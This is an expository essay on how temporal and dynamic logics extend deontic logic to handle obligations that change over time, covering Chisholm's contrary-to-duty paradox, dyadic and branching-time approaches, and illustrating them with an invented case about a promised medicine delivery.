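# Temporal and dynamic logics for obligations that change with circumstances

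## How obligations change, and the logical tools for describing it

Deontic logic is the study of reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, which Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, translate as "what is binding" or "proper". Its best-known systems deal with what follows from what at a single point, such as whether someone who must return a friend's car may also keep it. But obligations in ordinary life change as people take them on, meet them, break them, get out of them, or learn things that alter what they ought to do. To describe these changes, logicians combine deontic logic with temporal logic, which deals with what holds when, with dynamic logic, which deals with what holds after an act or event, or with both.

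An invented case illustrates what such a combination has to handle. Mara promises her neighbour, who is ill in bed, to bring his medicine by six this evening. The day could then go five ways.

- Mara hands over the medicine at half past five. She has discharged her obligation and has no duty to bring the medicine again.
- Six o'clock passes with the medicine still in her bag. She has violated the obligation, and now she owes her neighbour a call to explain.
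- On the way she passes an injured cyclist, with nobody else about. If she stops to help, she will be late.
- A pharmacist tells her that the manufacturer recalled this medicine at noon because it is unsafe.
- The neighbour rings at four and releases her from the promise, without giving a reason. Mara has neither met the obligation nor broken it. He has cancelled it.

### Norms and the obligations they yield

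What Mara ought to do changes in every version, but the rules stay the same in most of them. A norm is a standing rule, often conditional, such as "if you have promised something, do it". An obligation is what a particular person ought to do in a particular situation. A change in the facts can create or end an obligation while the norm stays the same.

Input/output logic is a family of systems built on this separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces it to work by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre from 2000 onwards. Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires. The user supplies a set of pairs and a set of facts. In the simplest version, the system outputs x as an obligation whenever a follows from the facts. This step from a conditional norm to an unconditional obligation is called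 detachment. Suppose the pairs include (promised, deliver by six) and (broke a promise, call). At noon the facts include the promise and no breach, so the output is "deliver by six". At one minute past six, if Mara has failed to deliver, the output includes "call", even though the pairs haven't changed.

In this example, though, "Mara promised" stays true forever, so the first pair would still yield "deliver by six" at midnight, even if she had delivered at half past five. The condition has to be something more like "Mara promised, has not yet delivered, and six has not yet come", so even a norm this simple needs a vocabulary for before and after.

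With the conditions repaired, three of the changes in Mara's obligations come from applying constant norms to new facts. When she delivers, the condition of the promising norm stops holding. When she misses the six o'clock deadline, the condition of the calling norm starts to hold. When she meets the cyclist, the condition of a norm about helping the injured starts to hold while the promise is still open, and the output contains two obligations she can't fulfil together. Detachment alone doesn't determine which takes priority. In the encyclopedia's parallel example, a lunch appointment conflicts with helping a choking child. Everyone would agree that the child comes first, but a logic can only reproduce that judgment if somebody supplies a ranking or an exception. The ranking may be as constant as the norms, so meeting the cyclist need not change any rule either.

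The pharmacist's case differs from the release because only Mara's information changes when the pharmacist speaks. The manufacturer had already recalled the medicine at noon. In one sense of "ought", her obligation seems to have lapsed then, and she only found out later. In another sense, what a person ought to do depends on what they know, as in the encyclopedia's example "Given what you know about their production, you ought not to buy these clothes". In that sense, Mara still ought to have been setting off at one o'clock, and the conversation changed her obligation.

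The neighbour removes a requirement by saying so, which a passer-by would not have the standing to do. Deontic logicians draw a related distinction between a norm and a normative proposition. "You may park here for one hour" can create a permission when someone in authority says it, or report an existing one when a pedestrian does, and on a common view only the report is true or false. Similarly, "You needn't come" removes the requirement when the neighbour says it, and reports that removal when his sister passes the message on.

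A modeller can treat a release from a promise as one more fact by writing "unless released" into the promising norm. This works well enough for something as familiar as a release, but much less well for changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new law against carrying other people's prescriptions, because the norm would need an exception for every future amendment. The line between new facts and new requirements therefore depends partly on how much the modeller writes down beforehand. Revising norms is a distinct enough problem that *Deontic Logic*, by Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, gives it its own section, apart from the question of whether norms can be true.

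### Standard deontic logic

The usual starting point is a system that descends from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Ernst Mally had published a symbolic logic of ought in 1926, but von Wright's work made the subject a full branch of symbolic logic. Much of its material was far older. According to Hilpinen and McNamara, 14th-century logicians defined permission and prohibition in terms of obligation, as logicians normally still do.

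Standard deontic logic rests on the notion of a possible world, meaning one complete way that things could be. For each world, the logic picks out some worlds as acceptable by that world's lights: worlds in which everything goes as it should. Then:

- Op ("p is obligatory") is true at a world if p is true in all of the worlds acceptable from there.
- Pp ("p is permissible") is true if p holds in at least one of them. It is shorthand for ¬O¬p, where ¬ means "not".
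- p is prohibited if p holds in none of them, which is O¬p.

Two axioms do most of the work, on top of ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

K lets obligations carry over through conditionals that are themselves obligatory. If Mara ought to deliver by six, and it ought to be that if she delivers by six then she leaves by half past five, then she ought to leave by half past five. D says that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited. It corresponds to the requirement that every world has at least one acceptable world. If p and ¬p both held in all the acceptable worlds, any one of those worlds would contain a contradiction.

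The logic deliberately lacks the principle Op → p, that whatever is obligatory happens. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, explains the omission with a self-driving car. If "the car should stop at the stop sign" meant that it stops in every possible world, the car could never run the sign, whereas people do break norms and a logic of norms has to allow for it. (The same survey classes standard deontic logic as an S5 system. That can't be right, because S5 contains the very principle that the stop sign refutes.)

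The system also has a rule that every theorem is obligatory. Together with K, this rule implies that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If q follows from p, then p → q is a theorem, so the rule gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Stephen Langton (1150–1228) had a counterexample to the corresponding principle about willing, which Hilpinen and McNamara restate for "ought". A man ought to visit his sick father, and if he visits his sick father, then his father is sick. Yet it hardly follows that the father ought to be sick. Logicians still disagree about whether to explain the counterexample away or drop the principle.

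The more serious problem for changing obligations is that the acceptable worlds are too good. Mara delivers by six in all of them. If she still hasn't delivered at one minute past six, the logic continues to use worlds in which she was on time, where she has nothing to explain and no reason to call. Roderick Chisholm turned this kind of case into a formal paradox in 1963. The encyclopedia gives another version, about a parent's duty to lock the front door at night. That duty exists only because there have been thefts and murders. It would have no point in a world where nobody had ever broken a norm, so it disappears if "ideal" means free of violations at all times.

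Some ways of strengthening the logic make change even harder to represent. Deontic logicians sometimes add axioms 4 and 5, which govern obligations about obligations. The online textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* points out that the two together require the system of norms to stay the same from world to world, and finds this implausible for familiar kinds of obligation. Using both axioms is also poorly suited to describing a law being amended.

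### Adding time

Arthur Prior, a logician interested in free will and the open future, introduced tense logic in the 1950s. He let the truth of a sentence vary with time and added operators for "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that". In 1977 Amir Pnueli applied a descendant of Prior's system to computer programs. This system, now called linear temporal logic, treats a run of a program as a trace, an endless sequence of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* calls it the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. Four of its operators matter for obligations, and each is easy to apply to Mara's afternoon if we treat each state as a minute.

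- Xp, "next": p holds in the next state. *In a minute's time the neighbour's phone will ring.*
- Fp, "eventually": p holds now or in some later state. *Mara will deliver the medicine at some point.*
- Gp, "always": p holds now and in every later state. *From now on the neighbour's door is unlocked.*
- p U q, "until": q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that one. *Mara keeps the medicine cool until she hands it over.*

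"Until" is stronger here than in casual English, because p U q requires that q eventually become true. The formula is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)), which means that either q is true now, or p is true now and p U q holds in the next state. A monitor, a program that watches for violations as events happen, can therefore check the present state and carry forward whatever must still hold.

The operators can also express a standing norm. The encyclopedia's example of a specification for a messaging system begins "Every time when a message is sent", and its formula begins with a G in front of a conditional. A norm can take the same form. The formula G(promise open → O(deliver by six)) stays the same, while the obligation inside it appears when the promise opens and disappears when it closes. Chisholm's paradox shows that the arrow used here, the plain "if" of propositional logic, is unsafe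 for some norms, but a G in front of a conditional is still the right form.

When a language contains both O and temporal operators, their order matters. OF(deliver) means that Mara now ought to deliver the medicine at some future time. FO(deliver) means that at some future time she will have an obligation to deliver it, which could be true even if she has promised nothing yet.

### One timeline or a branching tree

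Linear temporal logic describes a single course of events. This is enough to judge an afternoon once it is over, but while the afternoon is still going on, it leaves out what could still happen. Suppose Mara's ride takes twenty minutes and she will in fact dawdle and be late. On a single timeline, "Mara will be late" is true both at noon and at ten to six, even though at noon she could still be on time and at ten to six she no longer can.

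Prior expressed the difference with a tree, an idea Saul Kripke had suggested to him in a 1958 letter. The points of the tree are moments. Each moment has a single past and possibly many futures, and a history is one complete path through the tree. At noon, Mara delivers on time in only some of the histories open to her, and at ten to six she does so in none of them. Her lateness is then settled, meaning true on every history still open, although she has not yet broken her promise.

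Modelling time as a tree requires deciding what "will" means. Prior worked out two answers and named them after Charles Sanders Peirce and William of Ockham. On the Peircean reading, "Mara will deliver by six" is true at noon only if she does so on every history through that moment. Since she might or might not, "she will" and "she will fail to" are both false. On the Ockhamist reading, the prediction is evaluated at a moment and a chosen history, so it is true relative to some histories and false relative to others, and a separate operator □ expresses what is settled. The Ockhamist language can express everything the Peircean one can, and more. But its reliance on a chosen history is awkward, because if the future really is open, nothing about noon picks out one history as the one Mara is on.

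Computer scientists also adopted the tree. Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli, in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, gave paired operators for properties that hold along at least one path and those that hold along all paths. The tree alone doesn't show which branches depend on Mara and which depend on the weather, so logics of choice and agency add that distinction.

### Two senses of "dynamic"

Logicians use the word "dynamic" for two rather different things, and papers on dynamic deontic logic can mean either.

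In propositional dynamic logic, actions lead from one state to another. The formula [α]p means that p holds after every way of carrying out the action α. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer added a marker V to this language for states in which a violation has occurred, and used it to define the deontic notions. An action α is forbidden if [α]V holds, so that doing it always ends in a violation. It is obligatory if [−α]V holds, where −α is the action of not doing α. At twenty to six, with a twenty-minute ride ahead of her, Mara is obliged to set off because anything else leads to a state marked V. The modeller sets the states, transitions and markers once, and Mara's obligations change because she moves to a different state. Meyer's definition depends only on the state in which an action ends, so it would not capture a duty to keep the medicine cool on the way. In 1996 Ron van der Meyden proposed a logic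 that also covers the states in between.

Dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of changing knowledge, represents events with operators that change the model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that these operators transform the model instead of following a relation inside it. Before the pharmacist's news, for example, Mara can't tell apart two worlds, one in which the medicine is safe and one in which the manufacturer has recalled it. She knows something only if it holds in both, so she doesn't know about the recall. The pharmacist's statement deletes the world in which the medicine is safe. The recall holds in the only remaining world, so Mara now knows about it, and a norm against handing over medicine that one knows to be unsafe applies to her.

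Deleting worlds is only one such operation. *General Dynamic Dynamic Logic* distinguishes it from changing which facts hold at a world and from changing the relations between worlds. The neighbour's release can be modelled as a change in the relations. If there is one world in which Mara delivers and one in which she doesn't, and only the first is acceptable, then O(deliver) is true. The release makes the second acceptable too, without deleting either world or changing the facts in it. O(deliver) is then false, and not delivering is permissible.

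Updating the model spares the modeller from having to foresee everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* notes that the modeller does not have to "hard wire" the results of an announcement into the model from the start. The modeller can also study a different order of events by reordering the operators. But someone has to write a correct rule for how each kind of event changes the model.

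The depth of the division is less clear. *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan, 2011) shows that, given a starting state of knowledge and a formula about what happens after certain updates, one can build a single temporal model that satisfies a translation of the formula. A sequence of updates can therefore be represented on a timeline. But the model is specific to that starting state and formula, so a modeller who later wants to ask about another event may have to build a new one.

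## Obligations that arise when another is broken

When Mara misses her deadline, she owes her neighbour a call. Deontic logicians call this kind of obligation contrary-to-duty, because it applies only when someone has broken, or is going to break, another obligation. Duties to apologise, pay a fine or refund a customer are other examples. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, also contains obligations of this kind.

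Standard deontic logic has no good way to write these obligations down. Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a story in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences in the story are consistent and seem independent, meaning that none follows from the others. For example, if the neighbours hated being warned about visits, the second sentence would be false, but the other three could still be true.

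### Deriving the contradiction

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation gives the first four lines below, and the remaining lines follow from them by the axioms K and D.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | first sentence |
| 2 | O(g → t) | second sentence |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | third sentence |
| 4 | ¬g | fourth sentence |
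| 5 | Og → Ot | from line 2, by K |
| 6 | Ot | from lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | from lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | from line 6, by D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and he ought not to.

Perhaps the translation causes the contradiction. The O is outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, so one might try moving the O. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, go through the four possible combinations. The three that avoid the contradiction all make at least one sentence redundant.

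- Suppose the second sentence becomes g → Ot. In propositional logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this one follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go. So does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn down their barn".
- Suppose the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t). Jones goes in every acceptable world, so in every acceptable world a conditional that begins "if he doesn't go" is true, however it ends. The third sentence then follows from the first. So does "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns down their barn".

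Together, the two changes make both sentences redundant. The barn example shows why this matters, since Jones gets no guidance from a conditional that is true whatever its consequent.

### Two kinds of detachment

The contradiction comes from detaching an unconditional obligation from a conditional one in two different ways. Loewer and Belzer take their names for the two ways from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan.

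- Factual detachment: from "if p, it ought to be that q" and p, infer Oq. This is how line 7 arises.
- Deontic detachment: from "if p, it ought to be that q" and Op, infer Oq. This is how line 6 arises.

If every conditional obligation supports both inferences, a contradiction follows however we write the "if". Jones ought to go, so the second sentence yields a duty to tell. He doesn't go, so the third yields a duty not to tell. Axiom D rules out having both duties. Loewer and Belzer conclude that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can allow both inferences.

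Both factual and deontic detachment are worth keeping. Willer (2014), in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, argues that without factual detachment it is hard to see how a conditional obligation could ever affect what someone does. Without deontic detachment, people couldn't work out what their obligations together require, such as that Jones ought both to go and to let his neighbours know.

James Forrester's gentle murder case, from 1984, reaches a contradiction without using deontic detachment, so giving up that principle isn't enough. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does murder him, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so by factual detachment he ought to murder him gently. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, and by inheritance, whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. This is the same principle that implied Langton's sick father was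 obliged to be sick. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones, which contradicts his original obligation not to. Claßen and Delgrande give a less violent version in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, in which a household robot ought not to touch an antique vase but, if it has to move the vase, ought to do so gently.

### Conditional obligation

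The most common reply is to express conditional obligations with a single two-place operator, O(q|p), read "q is obligatory given p", instead of combining O with an ordinary "if". Bengt Hansson and others developed logics with this operator, called dyadic logics, from the late 1960s on. They ranked worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(q|p) is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds, and plain Oq is true if q holds in the best worlds overall.

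Chisholm's story is now easy to model. In the best worlds Jones goes and tells. Among the worlds where he stays at home, the best are those where he says nothing. All the obligations are true and consistent with his staying at home, and none of the four sentences follows from another. The same approach handles the gentle murder, because the best worlds contain no murders and the best of the worlds with murders contain only gentle ones.

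On this reading deontic detachment is valid. If p holds in all the best worlds, then the best p-worlds are the best worlds, so whatever is true in all of one is true in all of the other. Factual detachment is invalid, because the real world may not be one of the best. So even when Jones has stayed at home, the logic yields "Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming" and not "Jones ought not to tell them", which is consistent but terrible advice.

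However, unrestricted factual detachment can produce conflicting obligations, because O(q|p) and O(¬q|p ∧ r) can both be true. Mara ought to deliver the medicine given her promise, but she ought not to deliver it given both her promise and the recall. If the promise and the recall are both facts, factual detachment yields both obligations. Loewer and Belzer therefore suggest that O(q|p) expresses only a *prima facie* obligation, one that further facts can defeat. They object that the logic then cannot express what someone actually ought to do.

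Azizah al-Hibri made the opposite choice, with a dyadic logic that has factual but not deontic detachment. Loewer and Belzer object that if Jones is going to stay at home, her logic implies he never had an obligation to tell anyone anything. It seems more natural to say he had one until it was determined that he wouldn't go. Loewer and Belzer instead attach times to obligations.

### Carmo and Jones's axioms

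José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a dyadic logic for contrary-to-duty cases and published versions of it between 1997 and 2022. For each context, meaning a set of worlds, their system specifies which propositions are obligatory. They lay down axioms about how obligations in one context relate to those in another, rather than deriving obligations from a ranking. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, finds that the axioms have undesirable consequences.

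The paper's example is an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F. Assume that if James gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and that if he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. Then:

1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C". Within this context "A or C" just means A, and one axiom makes obligation depend only on what a proposition amounts to within the context.
2. Given C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C", for the same reason.
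3. Given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C", because another axiom carries over to a combined context anything obligatory in both of its parts.
4. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C", because a third axiom preserves an obligation in any narrower context where someone can still meet it.
5. With A out of the question, "A or C" just means C. So given B, C or D, the grade ought to be a C.

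A student who can't get an A is obliged to get a C, even though a B is available and better.

The problem arises at the fourth step. "A or C" was obligatory only because an A was, yet the axiom keeps it obligatory after an A is no longer possible. Ranking the worlds avoids this problem. The best grade among B, C and D is a B, so "A or C" is no longer obligatory when only those grades remain. On that approach, when the context narrows, an obligation is guaranteed to persist only if some of the best worlds remain.

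Kjos-Hanssen proves more generally, from four of the axioms, that once an obligation is broken, every outcome that is still possible becomes obligatory. In Mara's case, she ought to deliver. If we exclude the worlds in which she fails to deliver and doesn't call, delivering is still possible, so it is still obligatory. When we bring those worlds back, an axiom about widening the context makes it obligatory that Mara either delivers or fails to deliver without calling. If she then fails to deliver, she can still satisfy that last obligation by not calling, so she ought not to call. By the same argument with calling and not calling exchanged, she also ought to call.

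The strongest version of the system, from 1997, adds that any two obligations in a context combine into one and that nothing impossible is obligatory. Mara can't both call and not call, so a model can satisfy all the axioms only by leaving out one of these possibilities. Kjos-Hanssen's classification shows that, for any finite set of worlds, a model of the 1997 system either contains no obligations, makes obligatory only what is already certain, or contains exactly one forbidden world and an obligation to avoid it. So there can be only one way for Mara to break her promise, and she has no choice about what she does afterwards. This means that the system, though designed for contrary-to-duty obligations, can't represent one that a person could either meet or break.

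Kjos-Hanssen checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so the derivations are hardly open to doubt. They rule out the 1997 system as a logic of broken duties, and the exam example counts heavily against the 2022 version. The proofs don't rule out every weaker selection from the axioms, and Kjos-Hanssen describes two that can represent a duty together with a fallback. In the smallest model of one, whatever is true in all the best remaining worlds is obligatory, much as in Hansson's approach. In the smallest model of the other, the only obligation is to be in exactly the best remaining worlds. That model can keep the axiom about narrower contexts, but it gives up inheritance, so "Mara ought to deliver by six" doesn't imply that she ought to deliver by seven.

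### The contrary-to-duty trilemma

It isn't obvious what a successful logic should conclude about Jones, because people can picture his situation in different ways. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) distinguishes three of these ways.

- He hasn't gone yet but still could, since there is a train tonight. He ought to go and to tell his neighbours.
- He has missed the last train and can't get there. Going would have been the best thing to do, but it's no longer what he ought to do, and he ought not to tell them he is coming.
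- He has missed the last train, and going was his duty, perhaps because he is a firefighter. He ought not to tell them he is coming. He also still has the duty, and he is breaking it.

In replies that rely on time, Jones passes from the first situation to the second when the train leaves. Only the third situation contains a contrary-to-duty obligation in the full sense, because only there has he broken an obligation. Some cases of this kind involve no passage of time. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot give the example of rules for holiday cottages: there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. A cottage with a dog therefore ought to have a sign, and it is in breach for as long as the dog is there.

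Two recent computational treatments also avoid Chisholm's contradiction without representing time. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lets a rule yield an obligation only if that obligation is consistent with the facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes norms as constraints that other considerations can preempt. Both seem closer to Won's second situation than to the third. If an obligation has to be consistent with the facts, then Jones's duty to help disappears once he is known to be staying at home, which leaves no duty that he has broken.

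Won sets three requirements for the firefighter's case. The logic should allow that Jones ought to go but doesn't, and it should allow the inference that he ought not to tell. It also shouldn't leave him with conflicting or absurd instructions, such as that he ought to go and not tell. The trilemma is that a logic based on ranked worlds can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

- If the real world need not be among the best, Jones can break his duty, but factual detachment fails and he never gets the instruction not to tell.
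- If the real world is always among the best, factual detachment works, but then whatever ought to happen does happen, and nobody can break a duty.
- Suppose someone contrives a logic with factual detachment and broken duties but no deontic detachment. "He ought to go" and "he ought not to tell" are then both true, so in the best worlds he goes without telling. But the second sentence of the story rules that out.

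The third requirement depends on the details of the case. Won gives a variant in which Jones ought to look after his child, won't, and so ought to hire a nanny. "He ought to look after his child and hire a nanny" sounds fine. The corresponding combination is absurd in Chisholm's story only because that story also says what Jones should do if he goes.

### Willer: conclusions that new information can defeat

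Willer keeps both kinds of detachment and gives up monotonicity, the principle that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. He treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to an information state, which he models as the set of worlds that the information leaves open. "Jones doesn't go" removes the worlds in which he goes. "Jones ought to tell" removes nothing if he tells in all the best worlds still open, and otherwise it fails. A state accepts a sentence if adding the sentence leaves the state unchanged, and it accepts a conditional if it would accept the second part after the first is added. An argument is valid if every state accepts the conclusion after being updated with the premises in order.

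There are four possible worlds: Jones goes and tells, goes without telling, stays and tells, or stays and says nothing. We can rank them by how well they fit the three obligations in the story. In the best world he goes and tells, so he ought to tell, as deontic detachment requires. Once we add that he doesn't go, two worlds remain, and the better one is where he says nothing. He then ought not to tell, as factual detachment requires. The two conclusions never hold together, because adding that he doesn't go produces the second and removes the first.

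In this simple form, though, the state no longer accepts that Jones ought to go and instead accepts that he ought *not* to, since he doesn't go in any remaining world. Willer therefore adds a step called downdating. If the information already settles whether Jones goes, we assess "Jones ought to go" against a wider set of worlds that leaves the matter open. In the best of those worlds, he goes. The information doesn't settle whether he tells, so we assess "he ought not to tell" without widening the set. Downdating also handles the gentle murder. Once we know that Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently, but it doesn't follow that he ought to murder him, because assessing that claim brings back the worlds with no murder.

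The order of the premises matters. If we learn that Jones isn't going and only then hear "if he goes, he ought to tell them", the conditional has no defined effect, because it presupposes that he might go. Willer finds this acceptable, and it does sound wrong to say that Mary isn't in New York and then add that, if she is there, she'll meet Alex. For anyone who disagrees, he also sketches a definition of consistency that involves trying the premises in different orders.

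Won objects that downdating makes some reasonable sentences false, such as "I ought to stay put because there are no options", and that it mishandles exceptions. Suppose Jones ought to help, ought not to help if he has flu, and has flu. Won claims that Willer's rules never yield "Jones ought not to help". That looks mistaken, because Willer proves that factual detachment, which yields this conclusion, remains valid with downdating. The state does stop accepting that Jones ought to help, but that is the right result for an exception.

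### Won: rules and judgements

Won's solution is that "ought" has two meanings. It can state a rule, such as a duty, a law or a point of etiquette, or a judgement about the best thing to do in the circumstances. Rules in this sense are broader than norms, since they include a particular person's duty to keep a particular promise. In the formal system, accepting a rule changes the ranking of worlds, learning a fact removes worlds, and making a judgement tests whether something holds in the best worlds that remain. Because learning a fact never changes the ranking, a rule stays in force after someone breaks it.

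This meets all three requirements. "Jones ought to go" is a rule, and he is breaking it. "He ought not to tell" is a judgement that follows from the rules and the fact that he isn't going. We can't join them into "he ought to go and not tell", because they are different kinds of ought. In the cottage example, likewise, the rule against dogs stands, and the judgement is that there ought to be a sign.

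The formal definitions are less convincing than the idea behind them. Won claims that before we learn whether Jones goes, the system supports the judgement that he ought to tell them. But the definitions rank each set of worlds using only the rules whose conditions hold throughout that set. While Jones might or might not go, "if he goes, he tells them" isn't one of those rules, so going without telling ranks equally with going and telling, and the judgement doesn't follow from the definitions. The problem looks fixable. If every rule counted against any world that breaks it, the ranking would match the one Willer uses.

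A harder problem is that anything we know for certain passes the test for a judgement, because it holds in all the remaining worlds and therefore in the best of them. Once Jones has stayed at home, the system supports the judgement that he ought not to go, and once Smith has murdered Jones, it supports the judgement that Smith ought to murder him. Willer introduced downdating to avoid this result, and Won counts it as an advantage of the two-ought account that it doesn't need downdating. One could reply that judgements are only about open questions, but then the logic has to include that restriction.

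Willer sees no need to suppose that "ought" is ambiguous, whereas Won holds that it is and lets the context of a conversation settle which meaning a speaker intends. Anyone who used Won's system to formalise a contract or a statute would have to decide which meaning each "ought" has.

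## What is obligatory at a given moment

Loewer and Belzer proposed attaching times to obligations. The usual way to do this is to evaluate O at the moments of a branching tree, as Richmond Thomason did in *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic*. He first presented the paper in 1970, and mimeographed copies circulated among deontic logicians for years before Risto Hilpinen published it in *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981). In the same collection, Lennart Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman applied their own tree system to contrary-to-duty obligations. J. A. van Eck published a related system in 1982. Patricia Greenspan had also used the time at which an ought holds to answer Chisholm, as *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic* recounts.

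### Obligation on a tree

Thomason (1981) gives a short version of the definition in a companion talk, *Deontic Logic and the Role of Freedom in Moral Deliberation*. The histories that pass through a moment are the ones still open at it. Each moment also has an "ought set", which contains at least one of these histories and represents the ways of doing everything one ought. Then:

- Op is true at a moment if p is true on every history in the moment's ought set.
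- □p means, as before, that p is settled, or true on every history through the moment.
- ◇p, "it can still be that p", is true at a moment if p is true on at least one history through it.

An ought set is never empty and contains only open histories, so Op implies ◇p, which means that nothing that has become impossible is obligatory.

One way to define the ought sets is to give every history a number and pick the open histories with the highest number. We can model Mara's afternoon as a small tree if we assume that nothing can go wrong on her twenty-minute ride. The tree first branches at twenty to six, when she either sets off or doesn't. Each branch divides again later in the evening, when she either calls her neighbour or doesn't. She owes him a call if she was late, but if she was on time, a call would only wake a sick man.

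| History | Delivers by six | Rings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 3 |
| B | yes | yes | 2 |
| C | no | yes | 1 |
| D | no | no | 0 |

At noon all four histories are open and A is the best, so Mara ought to deliver by six and ought not to ring. Suppose she is still at home at ten to six. Only C and D are open, and C is better, so she ought to ring. She is no longer obliged to deliver by six, even though the deadline hasn't passed, because she can't meet it. At one minute past six the same two histories are open and she still ought to ring. Her obligations change during the day because some histories are no longer open, while the values stay the same.

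The definition has the awkward consequence that anything settled is obligatory. Mara is late on both C and D, so at ten to six it is "obligatory" that she is late. Won's judgements ran into the same problem. Thomason regards this as harmless, since nobody deliberates about the inevitable. Marra (2013), in *What should have been the case*, replies that an ought about the inevitable is useless as advice, which seems right. The problem is easy to fix. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, define a stricter operator that amounts to Op ∧ ¬□p, so that p is obligatory only if it could still fail to happen. By that standard, ringing is obligatory at ten to six and being late isn't.

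Using one set of numbers for the whole day causes a different problem. If we add a history in which the neighbour releases Mara at four and she stays at home, it should presumably get a 3, because nothing goes wrong in it. But then some of the best histories open at noon contain no delivery, and the most we can say at noon is that she ought to deliver unless he releases her. Thomason's definition is more flexible, because it lets each moment have its own ought set. The set at noon can contain only histories with a delivery, while the set at five past four can include histories without one.

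Thomason also accepts the odd consequence that if he ought to pay you $50 tomorrow, he ought not to have a disabling heart attack. That obligation means he pays on every history in his ought set, so he has no such heart attack on any of them. He grants that this would be a peculiar thing to say but denies that it is false, because he thinks "oughts are risky". Logics of agency avoid the conclusion by tying obligations to what a person can choose.

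He also argues that each person needs a separate ought set. Suppose a referee ought to report on a paper within a week, and the journal's editor ought to decide within a week of getting the report. If they shared one ought set, the editor would already be obliged to decide within two weeks, which is wrong because the referee may be late. Deontic detachment therefore needs care when one person's duty depends on another person doing theirs.

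### The temporal reply to Chisholm

Mara's evening has the same form as Chisholm's four sentences, and on the tree we can say when each of them is true.

1. *Mara ought to deliver by six.* This is true at noon. It is false after twenty to six if she hasn't left.
2. *It ought to be that if she delivers by six, she doesn't ring.* This is true at noon, because on A she delivers and doesn't ring. At ten to six it is still true, but only because she can no longer deliver in time.
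3. *If she doesn't deliver by six, she ought to ring.* We read this as a norm about every moment: whenever it is settled that she won't deliver by six, she ought to ring. It is true throughout the tree.
4. *She doesn't deliver by six.* At noon this is true on C and D and false on A and B. It is settled only after twenty to six.

At noon, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Mara ought not to ring, by deontic detachment. At ten to six, sentence 4 is settled, so sentence 3 implies that she ought to ring, by factual detachment. The two obligations hold at different moments, so axiom D doesn't rule them out. The sentences are independent; for example, if we swap the values of C and D, sentence 3 becomes false and the others keep their truth values.

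So both kinds of detachment can be kept, as long as factual detachment applies only once its condition is settled. On history C, it is already true at noon that Mara won't deliver. If that were enough to detach an obligation, she would have a duty to ring and a duty not to ring at the same time.

The reply works well here because the call comes after the failure. It works equally well for Marra's version of the story, in which Smith ought not to rob Jones, ought to be punished if he does, and ought not to be punished if he doesn't. Smith ought not to be punished before the robbery, but he ought to be punished after it.

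It works less well when the two acts happen together, as in the gentle murder. Suppose Smith can refrain from murdering Jones, murder him gently or murder him brutally. While all three options are open, his only obligation is not to murder. Once he has murdered Jones, both the murder and its manner are settled. There may be no moment in between when the murder is settled but the manner is still up to him, and in that case he never has an obligation to be gentle. The ranking puts the gentle murder above the brutal one, but this makes no difference to what he ought to do, because O depends only on the best open histories.

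Chisholm's own story is harder still because, as Claßen and Delgrande note in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, someone who is going to help ought to tell the neighbours beforehand. When Jones has to decide whether to tell them, he can still go, and he ought to tell them because in the best history he tells them and goes. If he then stays at home, he ends up in the worst history, with the neighbours waiting for him, even though he has done exactly what the logic required up to that point. The obligation not to tell arises only if, before he tells them, something such as the last train leaving settles that he will not go.

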